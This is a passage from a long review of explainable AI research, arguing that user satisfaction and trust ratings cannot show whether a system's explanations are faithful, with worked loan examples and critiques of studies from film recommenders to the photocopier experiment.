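Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, reserve the word "explanation" for an honest account of the mechanism, as Ehsan and colleagues do. To study such explanations, they replaced the algorithm with people. Test subjects described films they liked and disliked. Crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay, then chose a film for one of these subjects from a list of 20 and wrote why. Balog and Radlinski believed the reasons were genuine because the workers were explaining their own choices.

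The workers' reasons were probably more genuine than reasons written by someone who had not made the choice. But the instructions asked each worker to write for one of Tintarev and Masthoff's seven aims, such as persuading the reader, and other workers then voted for the best texts. One of the winners for transparency recommended *The Lion King* to someone by saying that it combined romantic comedy, mystery, documentary and several other things the person liked. That is almost certainly not a full and accurate account of how anyone chose the film.

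The test subjects rated the explanations against seven statements, one for each aim. Ratings for several aims were strongly correlated. Satisfaction was correlated with many of the other aims, while scrutability was more distinct. As with Everett's students, a general impression may have influenced most of their answers. The aims could also be related in fact, since an explanation may be more pleasant to read because it helps someone to decide.

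Balog and Radlinski measured transparency by asking users whether they agreed that an explanation "helps me to understand what the recommendation is based on", but users can agree with that and be wrong. Two recent studies of film explanations written by language models, *From latent factors to language* (2025) and *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), also have users rate transparency alongside satisfaction. The first relies on users' own judgment for effectiveness too, asking whether they feel able to make an informed decision. Bilgic and Mooney's bar chart might well have scored highly on that measure, since the people who saw it did not know at the time that their expectations were too high.

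### Justifying a classifier's predictions

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as shares that will rise and shares that will fall. Biran and McKeown built their justifications for a classifier that used logistic regression, a method that multiplies each fact about a share by a weight and adds up the results, so each fact's contribution can be calculated exactly, as with the loan model.

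Their program compares two numbers for each fact. The effect is the fact's weight multiplied by its value for this share. The importance is the weight multiplied by the fact's average value among shares in the predicted category, so it measures what the fact would normally contribute. If a fact has a weight of 2 and averages 0.8 among shares that rise, its importance for a prediction of a rise is 1.6. If its value for this particular share is only 0.1, its effect is 0.2, and the program reports that evidence normally expected for a rise is missing. It can also report evidence that is unusually strong or points the other way.

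If an explanation shows that the program predicted a rise without the evidence that usually supports one, the reader can see that the prediction may be wrong. Most explanations discussed so far in this section gave only reasons to follow the advice.

The program also adds sentences from Wikipedia, which the classifier did not use, to define the facts and suggest why they might matter. The justification is therefore faithful in what it reports about the evidence, but it also includes general knowledge to make it more convincing. For more complicated models, Biran and McKeown suggested describing a simple local approximation instead, so the part about the evidence would be only as faithful as the approximation.

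Biran and McKeown cited a music study to support the claim that people prefer systems with justifications. The rise in satisfaction in their own share-price experiment, described earlier, is better support. The music study, which covered five recommenders, reported as a preliminary result that users liked recommendations more when they perceived them as transparent. But people may perceive a system as transparent partly because they like what it recommends. The share-price experiment avoided this problem because the researchers controlled who saw a justification.

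They also measured decisions by asking participants, who had no special experience of investing, whether they would buy or avoid each share. The two who made the most virtual money received a bonus. The participants gave 1,948 answers, one for each version of each prediction. The table gives the results for the bare prediction and for the fullest justification.

| | Prediction only | Chart and text |
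|---|---|---|
| Said the information helped | 45.79% | 84.39% |
| Agreed with the classifier | 85.22% | 81.31% |
| Made the right decision | 23.85% | 32.17% |

The last row looks strange, because someone tossing a coin would be right half the time. Part of the explanation is that the participants were very cautious in a market where buying every share would have been the best policy. The paper's other figures imply that about 79 per cent of the shares rose, and that people who saw only the prediction bought about 22 per cent of them.

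The justifications still seem to have helped. Because every version covered the same predictions, we can work out what changed. Let x be the change in how often people followed a correct prediction and y the change in how often they followed a wrong one, both in percentage points of all cases. Following a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one makes a decision right, so

x − y = 32.17 − 23.85 = 8.3

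x + y = 81.31 − 85.22 = −3.9

which gives x = 2.2 and y = −6.1. People who saw the full justification followed slightly more of the correct predictions and clearly fewer of the wrong ones. That is an improvement in appropriate reliance, whereas people who had simply become more suspicious of the classifier would have followed fewer predictions of both kinds.

These calculations depend on published figures that conflict with Biran and McKeown's statement that the classifier predicted rises and falls about equally often. People who bought only 22 per cent of the shares could have agreed with such a classifier at most 72 per cent of the time, but the reported agreement is 85 per cent. The statement may refer to a different set of predictions, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the direction of the result is more believable than its exact size. The experiment also covered only one fortnight,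 in July 2016.

Improved decisions are better evidence than improved satisfaction that a justification contains useful information. A text unrelated to the shares or the classifier could make people happier, but it would be unlikely to help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. However, the justifications also contained facts about the shares, which might have helped even someone with no interest in how the classifier worked. Biran and McKeown could not tell whether the useful information was about the shares or the classifier, because all their justifications drew on the classifier's real weights. They would have needed another group of participants, who read equally fluent justifications that named the wrong evidence. Later decision experiments have tried to separate these possibilities.

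## Why a satisfaction score cannot show that an explanation is faithful

Biran and McKeown did not compare true justifications with false ones. Critics of satisfaction scores start from an extreme case of that comparison, in which both justifications are the same text.

Suppose a second lender uses the loan model from the first section with the weights swapped, so that income counts for 0.9 and postcode for 0.1. Someone with a low income and an unfavoured postcode applies to both lenders.

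| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 × postcode + 0.1 × income | 0.1 × postcode + 0.9 × income |
| Decision | refuse | refuse |
| Message | "Your income is too low" | "Your income is too low" |
| Decision if the applicant's income rises | refuse | approve |

The message is faithful to lender B's model but not to lender A's. The applicant sees the same decision and the same words from both lenders, so they have no reason to rate one message higher than the other.

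A rating can depend on the decision, the wording and whatever the reader already believes. The model can influence it only through the decision and the wording, so when those are identical, the rating cannot reflect a difference between the models. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

odds that the message is true after the rating = odds before × (chance of this rating if the message is true / chance of this rating if it is false)

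The two chances are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. If half of the lenders who send this message send it truthfully, a rating of 5 out of 5 leaves the probability that it is true at one half. Asking a thousand applicants would give a precise estimate of how much people like the message, but it would not change that probability.

### One case and many cases

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved a related result about companies that explain their decisions to users over the internet. They compare such a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but says it is because of their white shoes. Someone he rejects can check that their shoes are white and that they were refused entry, and both facts fit the stated reason.

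The proof relies on the fact that, of all the possible yes-or-no models that use only permitted facts, exactly half give the same decision as the company's real model in any particular case. The company can explain one of these models instead of its real one, so a user with only one explanation can never rule out this kind of deception.

Comparing several cases can expose a false explanation. If the bouncer admits someone else in white shoes, the shoes were not the reason. In the loan example, lender A would be exposed if it gave a loan to an applicant from the favoured district with an equally low income. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a pair like this exists whenever a model depends on a hidden ground, but it may be hard to find. They trained neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers and treated age, employment, sex and foreign status as the hidden grounds. Swapping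 all four between customers changed the decision only about 4 per cent of the time. Depending on the ground, a tester would need from over a hundred to a few thousand comparisons to be confident that a lender was not using it.

The identical-text argument is strongest for someone who sees one decision about themselves, like the loan applicant. People who work with a system every day may notice that its stated reasons don't fit its behaviour. A satisfaction study would detect the mismatch only if participants saw enough related cases and compared them.

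### How the critics have put the case

Herman gave a reason to expect satisfaction scores to make explanations less faithful. People tend to trust explanations that match their expectations, so if they have wrong expectations about a model, an explanation can score higher by becoming less faithful. Researchers then publish the methods with the best scores and others copy them, so the bias can build up even if nobody intends to deceive. If lender A tested "your postcode" against "your income is too low" and kept the message that applicants preferred, it might well keep the false one. Herman's argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that reports no experiment measuring the size of the effect.

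Herman's first remedy was to produce explanations in two steps. A designer might approximate a model with a decision tree (a branching series of questions) 40 levels deep, then cut it to 10 levels so that people can read it. The designer can check the first tree against the model without asking any users, and can then see how much accuracy the cut costs. The second remedy was to write users' expectations into the formula that the designer optimises, as a penalty:

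penalty = C × sum over cases of (output the user expects − output the explanation predicts)²

Here C is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. The explanation still shifts towards what users expect, but the designer can see how far it shifts and adjust the amount. Herman acknowledged that measuring people's expectations would be expensive and incomplete.

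Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) take up Herman's warning in *Explaining Explanations*. They distinguish an explanation's interpretability (how well people can understand it) from its completeness (how accurately it describes the system's operation). Printing every operation of a neural network would explain it completely, but one widely used image classifier performs about ten billion operations on a single picture. Nobody could use that printout, so some simplification is unavoidable. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to simplify an explanation to raise trust if users cannot understand the simplification's limits, and worse if the designer has optimised it to hide undesirable features of the system. They want researchers to test a method at several levels of detail, from the simplest to the most complete, and not only at the level users like best.

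Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that simplified models of AI systems can be very useful to experts who know the models' limits, but can mislead a lay user who takes them for a description of how the system works. Their example is Newton's laws, which engineers use safely because they know where the laws stop working. A satisfaction questionnaire does not show whether the respondent knows a model's limits.

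Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, made a more general complaint about method. They wrote that much of the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They thought this a reasonable first test, since explanations are for people, but too vague for comparing methods. They divided evaluations into three kinds:

- In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task, as when doctors make diagnoses with a system's help.
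- In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations.
- In functionally grounded evaluation, nobody takes part, and researchers calculate a stand-in for quality, such as how few factors an explanation contains.

Their main rule was that the evaluation should match the claim. A satisfaction study can support a claim that users are satisfied, but a claim that users understand the model needs a different test. One of the tests they suggested is forward simulation, in which people read an explanation and predict the model's output. Suppose someone reads "your income is too low" and has to predict the decision for an applicant with a low income and a favoured postcode. They will probably predict a refusal, which is right for lender B and wrong for lender A. The same explanation therefore scores differently for the two lenders, because the correct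 answer depends on the model's behaviour.

Jacovi and Goldberg drew the strictest conclusion, that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. They reasoned that people who understood a model well enough to judge whether an explanation of it was true would not need the explanation. They also ruled out using people's success at a task as evidence of faithfulness, and illustrated why with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text, supposedly to show what its answer depended on. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. But every explanation would be false, because the answer did not depend on the highlighted words or marks.

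This example is artificial, but it shows that the critique applies to improved decisions as well as to satisfaction. People can still take part in the tests despite the ban on human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves describe forward simulation as one way to check an explanation against a model. The test must be able to prove the explanation wrong by comparing it with the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise argues that a check on a verbal description of what happens inside a language model is worthless unless it could refute the description, and that plausibility to a reader is not such a check.

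### Satisfaction and faithfulness may still go together

Real explanations differ in wording, so the faithful ones might still tend to get higher ratings. Suppose 60 out of 100 explanations are faithful, and readers give high ratings to 42 of these and to 20 of the 40 unfaithful ones. A high rating is then weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because it raises the chance from 60 per cent to 42/62, or 68 per cent.

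To learn those figures, a researcher would first have to use some other method to find out which explanations were faithful. The ratings might then serve as an easier substitute for that method on similar systems. But if designers began to aim for high ratings, the relationship between ratings and faithfulness could easily weaken, for the reason Herman gave.

Some researchers have tried to improve faithfulness and then checked that people still find the explanations plausible. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training language models so that their explanations depend on the same parts of the input as their answers. Three annotators rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a three-point scale. The average was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. This suggests that the training did little harm to plausibility, which is all the ratings were meant to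 check. The result is weak evidence about whether people can detect faithfulness, because the original ratings were so close to the maximum that they could hardly rise. Experiments that deliberately make explanations less faithful are a better test.

Satisfaction is also worth having for its own sake. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, searched more than 100 publications and listed 29 aims that explanations are supposed to serve. These include satisfaction, finding bugs, assigning responsibility and verifying that a system does what it should. A company that only wants people to enjoy a film recommender may reasonably care most about satisfaction.

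### Can reasons justify a decision without describing the mechanism?

When people ask why an official made a decision, they often want to know whether there were good reasons for it, and care little about its physical causes. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) makes this point about AI as well. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli uses this point to defend simplified explanations.

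Zerilli starts from Daniel Dennett's idea that the easiest way to predict a chess program is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. Tracing the currents in its circuits would take far longer. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is short and lets us predict what the program will do, and Zerilli argues that this is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to hear the two or three considerations that persuaded its members, and scans of the members' brains would not help. A machine that does an official's job should normally have to meet the same standard.

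This is a good argument against demanding a complete account of the mechanism. But it does not show that satisfaction scores measure faithfulness, because Zerilli requires explanations to predict behaviour. He thinks successful prediction provides the evidence he wants that the stated factors affected the decision. "Your income is too low" gives the wrong prediction for two of the four possible applicants to lender A, however much people like it.

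A harder case for Zerilli is the one from the first section in which 95 out of 100 applicants have the same value for income and district. There the income message predicts 95 per cent of lender A's decisions. Zerilli accepts a similar explanation when he imagines a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, and an explanation that cites race, which is correlated with both. He calls the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. That might be enough for someone studying a model's overall effects, but not for an applicant who raises their income without moving house, because that applicant is one of the few for whom the prediction fails. A test can distinguish income from district only if it includes cases in which they lead to different decisions.

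Zerilli's defence also relies on a comparison with people, who don't describe processes in their brains when they give reasons either. He and three colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. According to Young (2022), the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly suggest that people accept unexplained human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

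There is evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked the participants to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

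Peters nevertheless thinks human reasons can be more trustworthy than a machine's, because people often try to live up to the reasons they give. A loan officer who says the decision depends on income may feel bound to approve the applicant when their income rises, even if the original refusal had another cause. Giving the reason helps make it true of later decisions. Lender A's message doesn't change its model, which will go on using postcodes. Peters claims only that this sometimes makes people more transparent, and some officials surely state one reason and keep acting on another.

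Günther and Kasirzadeh reject the demand for equal treatment more directly. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, they argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in some situations. Even if the standards should be equal, satisfaction scores would not show whether an explanation is faithful, just as readers' ratings of a judge's written opinion cannot show what actually led the judge to the decision.

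### Purposes that do not need faithfulness, and purposes that do

An explanation used for teaching does not need to be faithful. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention a system that gives students hints on their homework, which researchers evaluate by the students' scores on a later test. A hint has to be correct about the mathematics, but it need not be the reason the program chose that answer. Even here, test scores are better evidence than satisfaction of whether the hints help, since students may like hints that teach them nothing.

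Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, propose a similar use for language models in medicine. A model would set out the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor would weigh the argument and decide. They also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to conflict with this proposal. The two claims are compatible if we distinguish between the ways a doctor might act on an explanation. A doctor can act on a test result after checking it in the patient's record, whether or not it influenced the model. But a doctor who trusts the model with the next patient because its reasoning looked sound needs the stated reasoning to be what produced the model's answer. The doctor also has to be able to spot a bad argument. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical language may convince a lay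 reader of reasoning that a doctor would recognize as flawed.

To debug a model, an engineer needs to know the real reason for its output. Zerilli describes a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the photograph, because most of the wolf pictures used to train it had snowy backgrounds. Researchers discovered this with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. "It is a wolf because there is snow" is a poor reason, and people would probably rate it badly, but an engineer can learn from it exactly what to fix. An explanation that cited the animal's ears and snout would please more people and conceal the fault. This is also why Jacovi and Goldberg oppose scoring explanations by their similarity to ones that people wrote, because people describe what a model should have used. Zerilli himself accepts that finding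 and preventing malfunctions can require a deeper account of how a system works.

Contesting a decision is a harder case for his defence, because he thinks simplified explanations are well suited to that purpose. In his example, a risk assessment tool gives someone a high score partly because of their Hispanic heritage. Knowing this would be enough to challenge the score's legality. But if the explanation had cited a more respectable reason, the person would be as badly placed to appeal as lender A's applicant. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the law should require justifications for credit decisions instead of explanations. Yet the European guidelines it quotes say a justification should include the categories of data used, why they are relevant, and how the profile built from them affects the decision. Lender A could not truthfully meet those requirements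 without mentioning postcodes.

Regulators also need true reasons, which a company may have a motive to hide. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using explanations to check for unfairness that designers did not anticipate and so could not test for directly. That works only if an unfair model produces explanations that reveal the unfairness. A regulator could instead submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, as Le Merrer and Trédan's result suggests. But the company may be able to stop an outsider from running enough of these tests by limiting queries or blocking the person making them, so the regulator may need a legal right of access to the model.

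## Questionnaires on satisfaction and trust, and how often research relies on them

The standard questionnaires don't include a direct question about whether an explanation is true, because most users could only guess the answer.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues designed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale for people who have worked with a system and read its explanations. They rate eight statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Slightly shortened, the statements are:

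- From the explanation, I understand how the system works.
- The explanation is satisfying.
- It has sufficient detail.
- It seems complete.
- It tells me how to use the system.
- It is useful to my goals.
- It shows me how accurate the system is.
- It lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the system.

None of these statements is about whether the explanation correctly describes the system. The one about accuracy refers to the system's accuracy, not the explanation's. The last one comes closest, because someone with a false account of a system will misjudge when to trust it, but they won't know that when they fill in the form. For example, someone who believes lender A's message will think they know exactly what would get them a loan.

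To choose the statements, Hoffman and colleagues showed nine drafts to 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each person marked every statement as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, and the final scale omits it. On an index of agreement from −1 to 1, the average was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among people with doctorates, below the 0.50 threshold that Hoffman and colleagues cited. They still considered this reasonably high agreement. The exercise was designed only to check whether the statements are about satisfaction, and it supports the claim that they are.

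Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether the scale could separate good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of familiar technology, such as a car's cruise control. Experts helped to write the good versions. The researchers wrote bad versions that were sparse, contained irrelevant details and were partly false. One wrongly described cruise control as keeping the engine's speed constant, rather than the car's. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. This gap is large, but with so few people it was not quite statistically significant by the usual convention. The published scale's eight ratings out of 5 cannot add up to more than 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version or a different scoring method.

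Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the bad explanations had three kinds of fault at once. The volunteers may also have known something about cars, while few loan applicants know anything about the lender's model.

Hoffman and colleagues intended the scale to be used alongside other measures. They hypothesised that satisfying explanations help users understand the system correctly, which then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They recommended measuring each step. A study that measures only satisfaction leaves most of their hypothesis untested.

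Ratings of different qualities also tend to be correlated, as Balog and Radlinski found with film explanations. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses ratings of 30 scenarios with counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to change for them to get a different outcome. Participants rated their satisfaction and seven other qualities, including completeness, fairness and trust, but not faithfulness. Scenarios rated highly on one quality were mostly rated highly on the others. The researchers used these ratings to build models that predict satisfaction. Designers who used such models to choose explanations could produce the bias Herman warned about much faster than by testing explanations on people.

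### Trust scales

One of the most widely used trust scales, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, includes the statements "I can trust the system" and "The system is dependable", as well as "The system is deceptive" and "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". The last two are closer to faithfulness than anything in the satisfaction scale, but they only measure whether people suspect the system of deceiving them. An applicant who believes lender A's message will disagree that the system is deceptive, so a false explanation can raise the trust score if people believe it.

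Hoffman and colleagues thought the statements about deception and suspicion all measured much the same thing, so they kept only one of them, "I am wary of the [tool]", in the eight-item trust scale they recommended for XAI. The other items cover confidence, predictability, reliability, safety, speed, whether the tool outperforms a human novice, and whether the user likes it. Hoffman and colleagues gave no new test results for this scale, but argued that it should be reliable because its items overlap with those of scales other researchers had tested.

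The trust scale has an item about liking the system, and the satisfaction scale has one about when to trust it. This overlap produces some correlation between the two scores.

A higher trust score is not always better. According to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), explanations should raise trust and satisfaction only where this is justified. A faithful explanation of lender A's model ought to lower applicants' trust in it. So before researchers can tell whether a change in trust is an improvement, they have to find out by some other means how far the system deserves to be trusted.

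### Explanations that raised trust in an egg cooker

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings for a machine without trying every combination. It estimates statistically how the settings affect the result, and uses the estimate to choose what to try next. *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of such a system on 213 people, who had to soft-boil eggs in a simulated cooker with six settings.

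Participants had up to five attempts at each egg and learned after each attempt whether it was overcooked or undercooked. For the first three eggs, they saw only the system's recommended settings, some of which were slightly wrong. For the next three, they also saw an explanation, which was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text, depending on their group. They filled in a trust questionnaire after each set of three.

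| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score, bar chart group | 60.2 | 62.8 |
| Trust score, rules group | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| Trust score, text group | 59.3 | 60.9 |
| Trust score, everyone | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| Perfect eggs, everyone | 29% | 54% |

Trust rose with every format, and the overall rise was statistically significant but small. The questionnaire has 19 items, each rated from 1 to 5, so a rise of 2.6 points is about 0.14 points per item.

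The improvement in cooking was much larger, and it may be the reason trust rose. The explanations listed which settings to leave alone and gave narrow ranges for the others. For an ostrich egg, the recommended starting temperature in one explanation was between 32 and 34 degrees, and the correct temperature was 34. People who cook more eggs perfectly with a system's help have a good reason to trust it, whatever they think of its explanations.

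Some of the rise could also come from practice, because the explanations always came second. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs so that participants could not reuse earlier settings, but they could still get used to the controls. Scores also rose on the questionnaire's measures of familiarity and general propensity to trust automation, which an explanation of egg settings shouldn't affect much. Practice seems unlikely to explain the whole jump from 29 to 54 per cent, but a group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown how much it contributed.

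The study supports the claim that useful explanations can improve both performance and trust. It does not show that trust depends on faithfulness, because all three formats gave the same information and nobody saw a misleading version. With 71 people per format, the study could easily have missed a small difference between formats, so it does not establish that format makes no difference, which is what the title suggests.

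### Accurate explanations that did not raise trust

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning people to read full explanations, shorter ones or none. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent is a program that uses its beliefs and preferences to choose actions from a tree of goals and plans. Software generated the explanations from this tree, and a person put them into plain English. Like MYCIN's explanations, they came from the structure that determined the program's actions.

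In one of Winikoff's examples, an agent fetches its own staff card before getting coffee from an office kitchen. The full explanation gives six reasons, including that a colleague whose office also has coffee is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the agent took its own card instead of borrowing someone else's. It needs only two reasons, that the agent has a card and that it prefers to use its own.

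Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff measured their trust with the scale from Hoffman and colleagues and analysed the answers of 104 people. The table gives the median scores out of 5.

| | Contrastive | None | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

(In one passage the paper gives the two figures for full explanations the other way round.)

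People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. With only about 35 people per group, this doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm. There was clearer evidence of harm when people rated their confidence that the system had done the right thing. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident than people who had read no explanation.

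Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. That fits an experiment by Lage and colleagues, described in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), in which satisfaction fell as explanations became more complex. Giving people more reasons may also have given them more to disagree with.

Winikoff also asked participants after every scenario whether they trusted the system, and compared these answers with their scores on the longer scale. Of the 131 people who had passed both attention checks, Winikoff excluded 27 whose answers on the two measures differed by at least 2 points out of 10. They may have been careless, but a single question may also measure something different from an eight-item scale, and people's opinions may have changed between scenarios. Several of the studies in the survey by Rong and colleagues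 measured trust with only one question, and their results deserve some caution if a fifth of attentive participants can answer the two measures so differently.

### People who thought they understood

The first statement in the satisfaction scale is about understanding, and people often overestimate how well they understand something. Most of us think we know how a bicycle works until we have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

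In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read machine explanations. They tested 40 people with a moderator present and 107 online. Participants played private lenders and saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests. A model made of 100 decision trees had predicted each borrower's risk of default, and coloured cells showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. In one request, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32 per cent. The colours were based on Shapley values, which use a method from game theory to divide a prediction among the facts that contributed to it.

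Participants rated their own understanding several times, including after trying to explain the model and predict its outputs. On average, their ratings fell in both studies. Chromik (2021) adds in his thesis, *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, that people who relied on quick intuition did worse on the tests than those who thought analytically, yet rated their understanding higher and were more confident in their predictions.

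A Shapley value describes what a fact contributed to one prediction, and in a complex model the same fact may have a different effect when the other facts change. Someone who sees a few blue cells for large families may conclude that large families always get a lower risk score, and discover the mistake only when they have to predict a new case. Researchers who measure satisfaction before such a test may be measuring this illusion of understanding.

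Self-ratings can also be too low. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding the same before and after they saw explanations of an AI system, but said in their own words that it had improved. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they judged themselves by a stricter standard the second time. Ratings in the study by Chromik and colleagues might have fallen partly for a similar reason.

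Results can also depend on who takes part. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, cites evidence that people new to AI gain less from explanations than experts do and are more prone to illusory satisfaction. Many studies recruit crowd workers, whose satisfaction ratings could therefore make explanations look more useful than they are.

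### What researchers measure

Rong and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 20 per cent of evaluations of XAI methods involve users. The table shows how they classified the 97 papers with user studies in their own survey. A paper can count in more than one row.

| What the researchers measured | Papers |
|---|---|
| Trust, by questionnaire or by behaviour | 31 |
| Understanding, by test | 25 |
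| Understanding, by self-rating | 22 |
| Performance of people working with the system | 20 |
| Satisfaction | 10 |

Critics who say the field relies mainly on satisfaction ratings are therefore exaggerating, at least for the leading conferences this survey covers. Tests of understanding were slightly more common than self-ratings of it. Only two of the papers that measured satisfaction used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Most used questions written for the study, which makes their results hard to compare. In 2019, Mueller and colleagues had already urged XAI researchers to report their instructions, measures and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do.

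The survey also casts doubt on Biran and McKeown's statement that users are overwhelmingly more satisfied with systems that justify their outputs. Some studies found a gain in satisfaction, and about as many found none. In one study, highlighting important words in a text lowered both satisfaction and trust. Trust rose in about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation or a random one. Explanations usually raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but test results were mixed.

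Rong and colleagues recommend using questionnaires and observed behaviour together because the two are often weakly correlated. Papenmeier and colleagues, for instance, found that people's stated trust did not match their observed trust. Buçinca and colleagues found that people may prefer different explanations in a simplified task than in a realistic one.

Researchers also measure satisfaction for purposes it does not suit. Shymanski (2025) reports in *Beyond Satisfaction* that a survey found measures of usefulness and satisfaction were most common when the goal was to make an algorithm transparent, to support trust and reliance, or to debug a model. An engineer debugging a model needs a faithful explanation and may learn most from one that users would dislike.

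Neither the egg study nor Winikoff's gave anyone a deliberately false explanation, and experiments that did so were very rare in the late 2010s. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, reviewed 21 comparative studies from 2015 to 2019, of which 17 included explanations. Fifteen of the 21 measured how trustworthy people found the model, but only three measured how trustworthy they found the explanation, and only two varied the explanation's fidelity. These counts are not estimates for the whole field, because Sperrle and colleagues searched selected conferences and journals and left out papers that covered few of the features they were interested in. They singled out as worrying one of the two studies that varied fidelity, in which Malin Eiband and colleagues found little difference in trust between real explanations and placebic ones, which look like explanations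 but tell the user nothing new.

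## Experiments with explanations that contain no information

Researchers can use empty explanations to test what a rating measures. If people rate "because the algorithm calculated it" as highly as an explanation they can learn from, the rating does not depend on how informative the explanation is. A few explainable AI (XAI) experiments have used placebic explanations like this one. The idea comes from a study of people at a photocopier.

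### "Because I have to make copies"

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) argued that people often respond to the form of a sentence without attending to its meaning. To test this, an experimenter approached 120 people just before they put money in a photocopier at the City University of New York, and asked to go first. The experimenter gave no reason, said "because I have to make copies", or said "because I'm in a rush". Having to make copies is an empty reason, since it is true of everyone who wants to use a photocopier.

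The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was large. Ellen Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant a small request out of habit if the request comes with something that sounds like a reason, but start to think about the reason when agreeing would be more of a burden.

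Later writers have often left out the results for large favours, where three quarters of the people who heard the empty reason refused. The statistics blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, for example, as writing that people accepted almost any statement with the general form of an explanation. Across both sizes of favour, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5 to 50 per cent. The post gives a standard error of 11 percentage points for this 12.5-percentage-point difference, so chance could easily have produced it.

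Even the result for small favours depends on a difference of only five people, 14 out of 15 compared with 9 out of 15. This difference is not statistically significant by the usual convention, since Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The original analysis reached significance by comparing the people who heard no reason with everyone who heard either kind of reason.

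Folkes tried a partial replication in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). People were less likely to agree when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick, so they were listening to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result. Ellen Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one their study is famous for.

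The photocopier study is weak evidence that people will be satisfied with empty explanations from machines. It measured whether people did a stranger a favour, not what they thought of the reason. Ellen Langer and colleagues also warned that people become self-conscious in a laboratory and may think more than usual. Someone asked to rate an explanation has to think about it at least briefly, and may notice that it is empty.

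### A diet app and a mathematics website

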